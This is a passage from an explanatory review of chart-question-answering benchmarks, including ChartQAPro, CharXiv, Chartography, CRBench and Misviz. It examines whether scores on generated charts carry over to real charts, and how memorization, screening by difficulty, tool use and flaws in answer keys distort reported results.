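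There is some reason to think the variants were harder. One reason is the unlabelled month described earlier. Another is that, according to Tang and colleagues, their annotators generally asked about each chart's core message. A designer will usually have made that message easy to see, but a script that changes the data is not written to do so. The human audit described earlier did not cover the variants.

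Two other facts suggest that memory is not the main cause. Tang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4.1 when they published ChartMuseum, so its developers could not have trained it on the published questions. Yet its accuracy fell from 50.7% on the originals to 39.2% on the variants. Some of the charts may still have been in its training data, because they came from public websites. Jiang and colleagues drew their sample from CharXiv's validation questions and answers, which had been public since 2024, but changing the data made little difference overall.

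Jiang and colleagues call the stale predictions consistent with possible memorization, but acknowledge that their analyses cannot separate memorization from randomness, harder variants, misreading and other reasoning errors. People could answer a sample of the variants to show whether the new data made the questions harder. The models could also answer the original questions without the chart. If they got a question right far more often than chance, they already knew the answer or could guess it.

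## What do generated charts leave out, and are collected charts representative?

Fresh data can stop a model from relying on memory, but a generator draws only what somebody programmed it to draw. For example, the script for products A and B adds no headline or arrow like those on the news chart, although a script could. Generated sets lack such features because their makers didn't think of them or have time to write the code, so the gaps differ from one set to another.

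Collected charts have gaps too. People often pick them from a few sources and with difficulty in mind, so the collection can differ from the charts that users bring to a model.

### Images

Charts collected from a wide range of sources include many that the early generators could not draw. *ChartQAPro* contains 1,341 images from 157 sources. Of the images, 258 are dashboards, which put several charts on one screen, and 190 are infographics, which build the data into an illustration. Together they make up a third of the set. DVQA, FigureQA and PlotQA have neither type.

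The team also measured variety as the average distance between pairs of images in CLIP's feature space. The average was 0.53 for ChartQAPro, 0.26 for ChartQA and 0.27 for CharXiv. By this measure, ChartQA and CharXiv, two of the best-known collected sets, are about half as varied as ChartQAPro. As with ChartGen, greater variety does not necessarily mean more realism, since adding unrelated photographs to ChartQA would also raise its average distance.

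*EvoChart* tried to make generated charts more realistic. It found that random settings in a plotting library often produce unrealistic themes and styles, so it used GPT-4 to write about 25,000 themes with suitable titles and units. A program then chose at random from over a hundred design settings. One of these imitates the way designers leave out some axis labels. The program prints every label 25% of the time, drops one in three 50% of the time, and drops two in four the remaining 25%. The researchers chose these odds themselves, and a count of labels on real axes would be a better basis for them.

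All of the images above are digital files, but people also photograph charts on paper and on screens. *ChartArena* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,400 charts of eight types in English and Chinese. A third are digital files, a third are photographs of printed pages or screens, and a third are photographs of hand-drawn charts. When a web search found too few photographs, annotators printed or drew charts and photographed them, with the uneven light, reflections and screen patterns of casual pictures. A model has to convert each chart into structured text, such as a table, and is scored out of 100 on how much of the content it recovers.

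Peng and colleagues gave a small open model, HunyuanOCR, two rounds of extra training. The table shows its scores on the 1,800 charts that plot numbers.

| Extra training | Digital | Photographed print | Photographed drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 49.7 | 37.4 |
| Four million mainly generated examples | 62.5 | 50.2 | 38.1 |
| The same, then 80,000 human-annotated examples | 63.1 | 57.8 | 44.9 |

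The generated examples raised the score on digital charts by about six points and the scores on photographs by less than one. The second round instead raised scores mainly on photographs. It combined human annotation with deliberate distortions such as warping, so the table does not show which of the two helped with photographs.

The differences between the columns are also hard to interpret because each column contains different charts. Annotators chose complex charts to copy by hand, which probably made the drawings harder to read for reasons unrelated to handwriting. The cleanest test would be to photograph the same charts that the model had read as digital files.

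### Questions

Templates produce only the kinds of questions their writers thought of. Hutchinson, Jianu and colleagues (2025), in *Chart Question Answering from Real-World Analytical Narratives*, started instead from what students had written about their own charts in 22 notebooks, submitted as final coursework for a ten-week data visualization course. Each student had picked a dataset, posed research questions, designed charts to answer them and written up the findings.

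Hutchinson and colleagues cut the write-ups into passages of at most 200 words. Without seeing the chart, a language model picked a quotation from each passage and turned it into a question with a correct answer. The model then wrote three wrong answers, and every question got a fifth option stating that the charts do not provide the answer. This produced 429 questions, of which a visualization expert kept 205, covering 103 images.

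GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, answered 69.3% of the 205 questions correctly, with an uncertainty of about six points either way. Random guessing would score 20%. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, scored 56.6% in its 32-billion-parameter version and 31.7% in its 7-billion-parameter version. The scores by question type support few conclusions, since only 22 questions ask for comparisons and nine ask about anomalies.

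Of the analysts' 205 questions, 68 ask for a value and 55 ask for the largest or smallest item. The earliest generated tests already included both kinds, which make up 60% of the total. Templates may therefore cover more of what people want from charts than their critics suggest.

Hutchinson and colleagues say that the mix reflects how the students analysed their data, but the researchers' procedure also shaped it. They had the language model fit each question into one of eight categories from the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test. The expert also removed questions about findings that had surprised the students, along with other reflections. Such findings are often the most interesting part of an analysis, but they are hard to turn into multiple-choice questions.

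Seventy-five of the questions involve several charts or views, which is a clearer difference from generated tests. In the worked example, such a question would be whether B spent most on advertising in the quarter when it outsold A, with the spending shown in another chart.

Some professional questions depend on a rule that is not on the chart. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) includes an engineering chart for sizing a riprap apron, a bed of loose stone that stops water from a pipe wearing away the ground. The question concerns a 48-inch pipe whose flow is too low to fall on that pipe's curve. In that case, engineers take the lowest value on the curve, 26 feet, and add the pipe's four-foot diameter to get a width of 30 feet. Many models extended the curve beyond the chart, and one invented a formula and answered 44 feet. A generator that computes its answers from plotted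 data would not produce this question unless its author knew the rule. It is debatable whether a failure here counts as poor chart reading or missing engineering knowledge.

Questions about real charts can still be unrealistic. One example question in *EvoChart* asks which country's GDP appears in "the third bar to the left of the longest red bar". This is a good test of whether a model can locate things in the image, but someone who wanted that country's GDP would ask for it by name.

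### Conditions of use

People usually see a chart as part of something else, such as a report or a conversation. ChartQAPro includes some of this context. Some of its charts come with a paragraph of text, and the answer may be in the chart, the paragraph or both. It also has 311 conversational questions (16% of the total), each building on the previous ones. In the worked example, "And in Q4?" would make sense only after the question about Q3.

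Even the notebook dataset, with its realistic questions, leaves out much of the original context. Hutchinson and colleagues gave the models the question and the images but not the student's write-up, which a reader of the notebook would have. Many of the original charts were also interactive. The team took a screenshot for every option in a drop-down menu, but they could not capture the values that appear when a reader points at a mark. Where a question needed such a value, they set the correct answer to "cannot be determined". Someone using the notebook could therefore answer some of the 33 questions labelled unanswerable.

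In a long document, a model must also find the right chart. GDP.pdf, a test from the data company Surge AI, has 100 requests from professional work, each with its PDF files. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model met 85.4% of the individual marking criteria. Surge AI's *Benchmarks*, its leaderboard page, shows a best score of 35% in November 2026. The gap probably comes mainly from different scoring. Anthropic gave credit for each criterion and said it did not use the stricter pass rate, which presumably requires a reply to meet every criterion for its task. The test also covers clauses and dosage tables, so neither figure measures chart reading alone.

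Conditions also include what the model can do with the image. The official version of Chartography allows no cropping, zooming or code. Anthropic ran it that way, then again with an image-cropping tool and a computer for running code. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6 | 83.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6 | 84.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6 | 86.2 |

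On the same images and questions, the tools at least doubled every score and narrowed the spread among the three models from 13 points to about three. The left-hand column therefore greatly understates how well a model reads these charts when its software lets it crop and measure images, and the right-hand column overstates how well it reads them without those tools.

### How test-makers choose collected charts

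CharXiv takes all its charts from papers on one preprint site, so it tests how models handle scientific figures but not sales reports or election maps. The notebook dataset comes from a single university course. The *EvoChart* team searched more widely for its test, EvoChart-QA. Like Wang and colleagues, they considered ChartQA's four sources too uniform. They downloaded 1,000 charts from 140 websites and kept 625 (the paper's abstract gives 650). Experts wrote 1,250 questions for the test, and GPT-4o scored 49.8%.

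Even so, EvoChart-QA has only line, bar, pie and scatter charts, and the experts discarded damaged or ambiguous images. Peng and colleagues required readable text and a single complete chart without heavy cropping. These rules keep the answers reliable, but they exclude images that users might well upload, such as a blurry screenshot with half a legend. Generated sets have the same bias because their images start out clean.

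A balanced set of charts can also be unrealistic. ChartArena has 50 charts for every combination of type, language and kind of image, so a third of its charts are photographs of drawings. This helps compare scores across kinds of image, but an average over the whole set probably gives hand-drawn charts far more weight than they have in use. ChartQAPro's mix depends on what its makers found and selected, and it has only eight scatterplots, too few to support any conclusion about how well models read them.

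Test-makers also filter by difficulty. ChartQAPro's annotators removed questions they considered too simple, such as those that only require retrieving a value directly. Direct retrieval is the most common kind of question in the notebook dataset, making up a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 90.5% on ChartQA and 55.8% on ChartQAPro, and the ChartQAPro team take the drop as a sign that older tests had overstated progress. This is partly right, but harder questions would also have lowered the score on ChartQA's own charts. Faults in the answer key, which the DatBench audit found in about a tenth of ChartQAPro's questions, would also have lowered the ChartQAPro score.

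Models wrote some of these questions. ChartQAPro describes its questions as "human-written", but nine team members wrote a first batch and then had GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude produce more from it, five per chart for each example. People removed or revised the weaker ones. The two people who answered each question agreed 66.17% of the time before they discussed their differences. The three model families that helped write the questions were also among those tested, so they may have an advantage on questions that suit them, although the later filtering for difficulty could just as easily have worked against them. Questions that a model drafts for a collected chart have much in common with the questions in generated sets.

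### Why a low score on Chartography is not an everyday error rate

Chartography has 100 charts with one question each, all written by professionals in fields such as medicine, engineering and finance. The charts include survival curves, wind roses, contour maps and Sankey diagrams, which show flows as bands of varying width. Three other experts checked every item. Where an answer needs estimation, the question's writer set an acceptable range for that chart, which avoids the problem with a fixed 5% margin. At launch, Garre and colleagues ran 18 models in 30 configurations, 20 times per question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, with 45.0% at its highest reasoning setting, and the others ranged from 9.0% to 39.5%.

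Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least one leading model had failed it, so the best model's failure on more than half of the questions doesn't mean that it misreads more than half of professional charts. Suppose that three models each answer 90% of the candidate questions correctly, and that their errors are independent. The finished test keeps the 27.1% of candidates (1 − 0.9³) that at least one model fails. Each model failed 10% of all the candidates, and all of those questions are kept, so its error rate on the finished test is 10 / 27.1, or about 37%. If the three models instead always failed the same questions, each would score zero.

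To calculate an error rate on the original candidate questions from a score, one would need to know how many questions the screening removed and which models failed them. Garre and colleagues do not report this information. Even with it, the result would apply to questions that experts submitted for a difficult test, not to the questions they ordinarily ask.

Screening also favours models that were not used in it. In the example, a fourth model with the same 10% error rate and independent errors would score about 90% on the finished test, against 63% for each of the first three. Real models share many of their errors, so the advantage is smaller. Some of the rise in scores since launch may still come from this effect, because newer models were not used to screen the questions.

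The charts' origins are another reason to doubt that they are representative. Professionals created 19 of the 100 for the test and found the other 81 online, most often on Wikimedia sites (15), at the US standards institute NIST (9) and at the US public health agency CDC (6). These are plausible charts for their fields, but a hospital's own survival curves or a factory's control charts would rarely be public. The 19 created charts fall somewhere between collected and generated, since they were drawn for a test but reflect a professional's idea of what such a chart looks like.

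The leaderboard's margins of error are also easy to misread. The 45.0% score has a margin of 1.1 points, which is so narrow that it can only cover variation between repeated runs on the same 100 questions. A new set of 100 questions from the same experts could raise or lower the score by up to about ten points.

Chartography is still a useful test, because its questions separate models well and the failures Garre and colleagues describe are informative. In one Sankey diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector and missed three thinner ones beside it. On three-dimensional surface plots, no model used the projected gridlines that help people read the plots. Screening is a sensible way to find weaknesses like these, as long as nobody treats the score as a forecast of performance.

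### Where leading models stand now

Several collected tests were hard when they came out but no longer are. The table gives the best scores in per cent. The later figures for ChartQAPro and ChartMuseum come from Garre and colleagues, the one for Chartography comes from Surge AI's leaderboard, and the one for CharXiv comes from a laboratory's own report.

| Test | Best at launch | Later best |
|---|---|---|
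| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 47.1 (GPT-4o, 2024) | 86.1 without tools, 93.2 with tools (April 2026) |
| ChartQAPro | 55.8 (2025) | 72 (July 2026) |
| ChartMuseum | about 63 (2025) | 86 (July 2026) |
| Chartography | 45.0 (July 2026) | 71.6 (November 2026) |

The best score on Chartography rose by 27 points in about four months, although Garre and colleagues present the test as resistant to saturation. In late November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 71.6%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 71% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 66.3%. The test is too small to separate the first two. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.2%, but it scored 86.2% when Anthropic let it use tools, so the leaderboard's order may not hold for software that gives models tools.

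According to the ChartMuseum leaderboard, the best score of 86% is approaching the 93% that people get. Surge AI attributes many of the remaining errors on older tests to mistakes in the answer keys. The company was introducing a replacement, so it has an interest in that view, but audits such as DatBench's also support it. Surge AI's own key has a small inconsistency. Its website gives a four-year-old girl's median height on a growth chart as 100.5 cm, while the paper gives 101.0 cm for the same item. Marking with a range helps here, because the accepted range of 100 to 101 cm covers both.

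Benchmark-tracking sites list a CharXiv score of 93.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card for the model, published in April 2026, gives that as the score with tools and 86.1% as the score without them. Garre and colleagues list 93% as the best CharXiv score without tools. This may be the same result, mislabeled, or it may belong to a different model.

Newer scores are higher but harder to compare. Mercor, a company that runs its own leaderboards, listed a best CharXiv score of 95.3% in August 2026. Its version has 5,000 questions, which matches the 4,000 descriptive and 1,000 reasoning questions in the public part of the test. The score therefore probably includes the easier descriptive questions, such as reading an axis label, and is not evidence that a model has overtaken Mythos Preview on the reasoning questions.

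Scores this high on a public test again raise the possibility that models memorized some answers. Anthropic searched its training data for CharXiv questions with distinctive answers and found most of the question-answer pairs there, even though it had filtered out the test's images. It then altered 100 items by hand, for example by asking for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Anthropic concludes that memorization contributes little, which fits the small effect that Jiang and colleagues found when they changed the data in CharXiv's charts. However, the altered items may have been slightly easier, which could hide a modest benefit from memorization.

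Mercor found the opposite pattern with its private extension of CharXiv. GPT-5.5 scored 94.6% on the original and 82.7% on the extension, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% and 82.9%. Two other models dropped by about 11 points. Without a description of how Mercor wrote the new questions, we can't tell whether they are harder or the models benefited from having seen the public ones. The ranking at the top means little, because the four models' scores differ by only 2.5 points on the original questions and 0.2 on the new ones.

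## Do scores on generated charts carry over to real charts?

Scores can carry over in level or in order. The level carries over if a model that gets 84% on generated charts also gets about 84% on collected ones. The order carries over if the model that does best on generated charts also does best on collected ones, even if its two scores differ. The order is enough for choosing between models, but judging whether a model reads charts well enough for a job requires the level.

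The cleanest evidence on whether score levels carry over comes from Jiang and colleagues, who redrew collected charts with code to make matched pairs. Redrawing changed the commercial models' average score by less than a point on charts from ChartQA and ChartMuseum, and raised it by about six points on charts from CharXiv. Drawing a chart with code therefore seems to make little difference by itself, except perhaps by sharpening a blurry image. The other studies that test the same models on both kinds of chart also change the data, the difficulty and the answer key, and their gaps are often much larger.

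### Estimating values without printed numbers

CRBench, the value-estimation test by Zhang and colleagues, has 2,101 questions about generated charts and 352 about collected ones. The collected charts come mainly from Statista, a commercial statistics service, and Our World in Data. An answer counts as correct if it is within 2% of the ground truth. The table gives accuracy in per cent for people and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of the 13 models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

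| Charts | Reader | Generated | Collected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.1 | 63.4 | −20.7 |
| Bar | People | 90.1 | 80.4 | −9.7 |
| Line | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4 | 60.9 | −25.5 |
| Line | People | 93.7 | 65.2 | −28.5 |
| Combined | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.0 | 47.2 | −23.8 |
| Combined | People | 77.3 | 52.0 | −25.3 |

The model's drop in score on real charts is poor evidence of a weakness specific to models, because the collected questions were harder for people too under this marking rule. On line charts and combined charts, which mix types such as bars and lines, people's scores fell slightly more than the model's.

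On bar charts, the model's score dropped 11 points more than people's did. That could be a real weakness, but the collected part has only 112 questions about bar charts (the only plausible number that fits the published percentages), and the 11-point difference is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

Part of the drop in human scores probably comes from the answer key. For the collected charts, a multimodal model proposed each answer and an annotator checked it by estimating the value by eye, so the key contains reading errors. If one careful reader estimates too high and another too low, their answers differ by more than either reader's error.

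A rough calculation shows how much an estimated key could lower people's scores on the collected charts. If people's errors follow a bell curve and 93.7% of their answers fall within 2% of the truth, as on the generated line charts, the standard deviation of their errors is about 1.1%. If the key for the collected charts has errors of the same size, the difference between people's answers and the key has a standard deviation of about 1.5%, and only 81% of answers fall within 2% of the key. People scored 65.2%, so an estimated key would explain less than half of the drop on line charts. The same calculation gives 76% for bar charts, where people scored 80.4%, so an estimated key could explain the whole drop on those.

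The rest of the drop presumably comes from harder charts. Zhang and colleagues describe the Our World in Data charts as often more complex, with long time series and many countries. One of their example questions asks for an expenditure as a share of GDP. The answer is 0.81, so the 2% margin allows an error of 0.016 either way. If the axis ran from 0 to 5 over 400 pixels, that would be little more than one pixel.

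Zhang and colleagues chose the 2% margin because people's estimates consistently fell within it in their study. But on the collected charts, people missed nearly half of the questions about combined charts, which suggests that a margin set on easy charts can be too tight for hard ones.

The paper also states that most models did about equally well on generated and collected charts, but this hides a gap for the strongest models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 67.8% on all generated charts and 56.8% on collected ones, a gap of 11 points. The generated part includes area and radar charts, which the collected part lacks and on which the model scored below 30%. On the three chart types that appear in both parts, it scored 78.6% on the generated charts, which widens the gap to 22 points. Weak models have small gaps because they score low even on generated charts. GPT-4o, for example, scored 22.4% on generated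 bar charts and 15.2% on collected ones.

All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. Garre and colleagues report that leading models now score 88% to 90% or more on ChartQA, whose charts come partly from the same websites. The gaps could therefore be quite different for current models.

### A set of generated charts that was harder

Models can also score higher on real charts than on generated ones. Tonglet and colleagues asked models whether a chart was misleading and, if so, which of 12 design flaws it had. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered the yes/no question correctly for 84.1% of the collected charts in Misviz and 67.1% of the generated charts in Misviz-synth. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.5% and 68.2%.

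Most of the charts are misleading, so a program that always answered "misleading" would be right about 69% of the time on the collected charts and 61% on the generated ones. GPT-4.1 scored 15 points above this baseline on the collected charts but only six points above it on the generated ones.

To find out why, Tonglet and colleagues sorted 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on each set by cause.

| Cause of the error | Collected | Generated |
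|---|---|---|
| Misapplied the definition of a flaw | 14 | 13 |
| Misjudged the size of bars, slices or other marks | 10 | 3 |
| Misread the axis | 2 | 14 |
| Complex chart | 2 | 0 |
| Missed a 3D effect | 2 | 0 |

The generated charts often have long axes with many ticks, and GPT-4.1 frequently overlooked uneven intervals on them. Together, uneven ticks, inverted axes and items in the wrong order account for about 59% of the misleading generated charts and 11% of the misleading collected ones.

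This difference in the mix could produce the whole gap. If a model detected these three axis flaws half the time and all other flaws 90% of the time, on both kinds of chart, it would catch 66% of the misleading generated charts and 85% of the collected ones, a gap of 19 points. GPT-4.1 actually scored 77.4% and 94.3%, a gap of 17 points. The best check would be to compare scores for each flaw or to reweight the generated charts to match the collected mix.

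The collected charts may also have been easier for reasons unrelated to chart reading. Tonglet and colleagues took most of their sound charts from r/dataisbeautiful, a Reddit forum for attractive charts, and most of their misleading ones from a Reddit forum for ugly charts and WTF Visualizations, a website that collects bad ones. A model that judged these charts by how polished they looked would often be right. Polish doesn't help with the generated charts, because the same plotting script drew both the sound and the misleading ones. The collected charts had also been public for some time, often with comments explaining what is wrong with them, and some may have been in GPT-4.1's training data.

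Other test-makers deliberately generate harder charts. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) builds a generated test from World Bank data because many of ChartQA's collected charts have few data points and have their values printed on them. Whether generated or collected charts are harder depends on which charts each test-maker chose to include.

### Training on charts that resemble the test

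GPT-4.1 was not trained on Misviz-synth, but Tonglet and colleagues also built systems that were. One was a classifier, a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of categories. It learned from Misviz-synth to name a chart's flaw, using the chart image and a table of axis labels that another model had read off the chart. The results table gives the percentage of misleading charts for which each system named exactly the right flaw or flaws.

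| System | Generated | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on Misviz-synth | 69.5 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.7 | 53.6 |

The classifier won easily on test charts from the generator that had supplied its training charts, but lost badly on all others. Nearly half of the misleading collected charts have marks whose sizes do not match their printed values, and only about 15% have more than one flaw. A program that always answered "size mismatch" without looking at the chart would therefore be exactly right on at least 32% of them, while the classifier scored 12.3%.

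The classifier's similar accuracy on collected charts (72.8%) and generated ones (72.5%) is weak evidence that such classifiers generalize on the yes/no question, though Tonglet and colleagues conclude that they do. The baseline on the collected charts is 69%, and the classifier scored close to that by calling most charts misleading. It caught 92.0% of the misleading charts, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 70% of the sound ones.

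A second system from the paper, a linter, checks axis labels against hand-written rules to find flaws such as a vertical axis that starts above zero. The rules do not depend on how a chart looks, but the model that reads the labels was trained on Misviz-synth and often failed on collected charts, whose axes are more varied. The linter's warnings were right 98.7% of the time on generated charts and 63.1% of the time on collected charts. The second figure is lower than the share of collected charts that are misleading, so a warning did not make a chart more likely to be misleading.

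Organizers of chart-recognition contests ran into this problem before people used vision-language models for the task. The programs in these contests turned chart images back into data tables, in steps such as naming the chart type, transcribing the text and reading the axes. *ICDAR 2019 Competition on Harvesting Raw Tables from Infographics (CHART-Infographics)* (Davila, Kota et al., 2019) describes the first contest. The organizers gave teams 198,010 training charts drawn with Matplotlib from public data such as World Bank tables. They then tested the programs on 4,540 more charts of that kind and on 4,242 charts collected from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers.

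The table shows F-measure scores for naming the chart type. The F-measure combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of charts of each type that it finds. A perfect score is 100.

| Team | Chart images used in training | Generated | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Supplied charts and many distorted copies | 99.8 | 88.3 |
| A-Team | Some supplied charts and two outside collections | 94.8 | 77.5 |
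| ANU-Team | Supplied charts only | 89.8 | 36.0 |

A fourth team's program barely worked on either set. Of the other three, the ANU-Team's program lost 54 points, while the others lost 12 and 17. Davila and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra training data, which is plausible, but the three programs also differed in design.

A single convention in the generator can cause failures in reading the axes of real charts. Every tick in the generated charts had a label, but many of the collected charts also had small unlabelled ticks, or ticks that only separated groups of bars. The one program that competed on both sets ignored such ticks, so the organizers changed the answer key for the collected charts to follow the generator's convention. The program still scored only 77.3 on them, against 99.8 on the generated charts.

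For the second contest, in 2020, the organizers added collected charts to the training data. *ICPR 2020 competition on harvesting raw tables from infographics* reports that results on the generated charts were sometimes near perfect, but the same models were weaker at extracting data from collected ones. According to the *Leaderboards* of the Competition on Harvesting Raw Tables from Infographics, the best program for naming chart types scored 100.0 on the generated charts and 94.9 on the collected ones. The only team to complete the whole task, from image to data table, scored 94.1 on the generated charts and 72.3 on the collected ones. However, one team's text reader did much better on the collected charts, scoring 80.6 against 54.2 on the generated ones.

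The organizers have since stopped relying on generated charts. Davila, Lazarus and colleagues (2024) explain in *CHART-Info 2024* that programs trained only on generated charts did very poorly on collected ones. They argue that people who make charts use knowledge of their field to choose a suitable chart type and convey a message, and that large sets drawn with a single tool capture little of the resulting diversity. The 2024 edition has 36,182 training charts and 15,093 test charts, all collected.

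Resemblance to the training charts can also raise a score on collected charts. In CRBench, ChartInstruct scored 16.6% on generated line charts and 45.2% on collected ones, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell by 25 points. CRBench's collected charts come mainly from Statista and Our World in Data, which also supplied many of the charts in ChartQA. Models that specialize in charts, such as ChartInstruct, have often trained on ChartQA or similar collections, so ChartInstruct had probably trained on charts in the styles of both websites. A test on collected charts measures performance on unfamiliar charts only if the model did not train on charts from the same sources.

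Training on generated charts can still improve how well a model reads collected ones. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 68,500 generated examples with written-out reasoning, then on 3,400 examples with a reward for close estimates. Its score on CRBench's collected charts rose from 45.2% to 60.2%, a larger gain than on the generated charts (60.5% to 67.0%).

The gain on collected charts is smaller than it looks. Before training, the model had already scored 56.8% on the same questions when Zhang and colleagues asked it to answer immediately, and training added only three or four points to that score. According to the paper's appendix, the training examples came from "our CRBench dataset". There were 68,500 training examples and only 2,453 test questions, so this probably refers to a larger pool from the same generator, but the wording doesn't make clear whether that pool included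 some of the test questions.

### More realistic, or only more complicated?

Some tests described as a step from artificial charts to real ones also use more complicated charts. For example, *RealChart2Code* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models a picture of a chart, asked for code that would redraw it, and compared the scores with those on two earlier tests of the same skill, ChartMimic and Plot2Code. The figures are percentages of the maximum score.

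| Model | Earlier tests | RealChart2Code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96.0 | 50.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 84.7 | 22.5 |

RealChart2Code concludes that skills shown in "simplified synthetic environments" do not transfer well to real-world visualization. However, five Python developers drew its charts in Matplotlib for the test, using real data from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website. By the definitions used here, these are generated charts with real data, like those in PlotQA, rather than collected charts.

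Several other things changed along with the data. Every chart has multiple panels or combines chart types. In one of the three tasks the model also has to process the raw data files, and in another it has to repair a faulty chart over several turns of conversation.

The scoring is different too. Judges give 0, 1 or 2 points for each of eight features, such as layout, colours and axes, so a chart with a small deviation in every feature gets half marks. Code that crashes gets zero. On the simplest task, redrawing a chart from its image, 82.1% of Gemini's scripts ran, and its average score was 9.0 out of 16. The average for only the scripts that ran would be about 11 points, or 69%.

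Crashes lowered Qwen3-VL-235B's score even more. Only 49.2% of its scripts ran on this task, compared with 91.5% on the closest task in ChartMimic. According to the paper, about a fifth of its solutions contained invalid instructions to the plotting library, often a request for a style that does not exist. These are coding errors that would have happened however well the model had seen the chart. The halved scores are good evidence that complicated charts are much harder to reproduce, but they don't isolate the effect of realism.

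*INTERCHART* (Iyengar, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the comparison because it tests models on both generated and collected charts. Each question requires a model to combine information from two or three charts. For the generated part, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the data tables, a program drew them as charts in varied styles, and people checked the results. The collected part has 768 questions about pairs of line charts from Our World in Data. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a plain prompt, with the charts joined into one image.

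| Model | Generated | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.8 | 28.9 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 26.6 | 24.8 |
| Idefics3-8B | 19.4 | 11.1 |

Every model did worse on the collected charts, and Iyengar and colleagues conclude that models do not generalize from generated charts to real ones. But the two sets also had different kinds of questions. Those about generated charts covered totals, averages and trends, while those about collected charts included finding a range of values across two charts and doing abstract calculations. Accuracy on the abstract calculations was only 15.6%. The questions about collected charts might have been just as hard on generated charts.

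The introduction to the same paper makes a more cautious claim, that the parts are meant to reveal different kinds of failure and do not imply that performance transfers from one to the next. This fits the data better. Separating the effects of realism and complexity would require both simple and complicated charts, generated and real, with the same types of question about each.

### Does the order of the models carry over?

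Even when the levels differ, a generated test could still pick out the best model. The usual way to measure this is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two tests and ignores the scores themselves. Spearman's version, written ρ (rho), is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are *n* models and no ties, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

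ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The table shows this for bar charts in CRBench, with scores in per cent for the seven models that did best on the generated ones.

| Model | Generated | Collected | Ranks | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.1 | 63.4 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 74.6 | 67.9 | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| ChartVLM | 70.4 | 50.0 | 3 and 6 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1 | 53.6 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
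| InternVL3-8B | 62.3 | 58.9 | 5 and 3 | 4 |
| TinyChart | 56.2 | 57.1 | 6 and 4 | 4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 51.4 | 39.3 | 7 and 7 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/336, or 0.64. For all 13 models they add up to 40, so ρ = 1 − 240/2,184, or 0.89.

The second figure is higher mainly because it includes four models that scored below 25% on the generated bar charts. Almost any chart test would rank those four last, which raises the correlation. People choosing a model usually compare good ones, so 0.64 is more relevant to them.

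But 0.64 is a rough figure. With 112 collected questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 4.6 points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 112). When the seven models are ranked by collected score, five of the six gaps between neighbours are smaller than that, so a new set of 112 questions could easily change the order. On the generated charts, ChartVLM and Gemini 2.5 Flash were one question apart. The true orders could be nearly the same, with chance accounting for the disagreement, or only weakly related, since two unrelated orderings of seven models reach 0.64 or more about 7% of the time.

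The same calculation for other chart types and other studies gives these figures:

| Comparison | Number of systems | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| CRBench, line charts | 13 | 0.84 |
| CRBench, line charts, same top seven | 7 | 0.56 |
| CRBench, combined charts | 13 | 0.96 |
| CRBench, combined charts, same top seven | 7 | 0.82 |
| INTERCHART, generated and collected parts | 6 | 0.94 |
| Misviz, naming the flaw, general-purpose models | 9 | 0.82 |
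| Misviz, the same nine and three systems built on generated charts | 12 | 0.17 |

In most rows, the models' ranking carried over fairly well, even where scores fell by 20 points or more. It also carried over to complicated charts. For the 14 models in RealChart2Code, the rank correlation with ChartMimic is 0.91, although the best models' scores roughly halved.

A high rank correlation does not show that two tests measure the same skill, because a model that is strong in general will do well on both. Among 17 open models, the ranking on *SYNCR* (2026), a test made of computer-generated videos, had correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 with two tasks based on real footage, and 0.78 and 0.87 after adjusting for model size. *SYNCR* warns that a general ability to understand video could produce these correlations, so they do not show that the test isolates the skill it targets. The same doubt applies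 to the chart comparisons, which cover models of very different strengths.

The last two rows of the table show when the ranking is least likely to carry over. The nine general-purpose models in Misviz had not trained on its generated charts, and they ranked in much the same order on the generated and collected charts. Adding the linter and two classifiers (one given only the image, the other also given the axis labels) cut the correlation from 0.82 to 0.17. These three systems ranked first to third on the generated charts but eighth to tenth of 12 on the collected ones. Anyone choosing by the generated results alone would have picked a classifier that named the flaw correctly in 12.3% of collected cases over o3, which did so in 58.8%.

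## Do scores on rendered tables carry over to tables found in the world?

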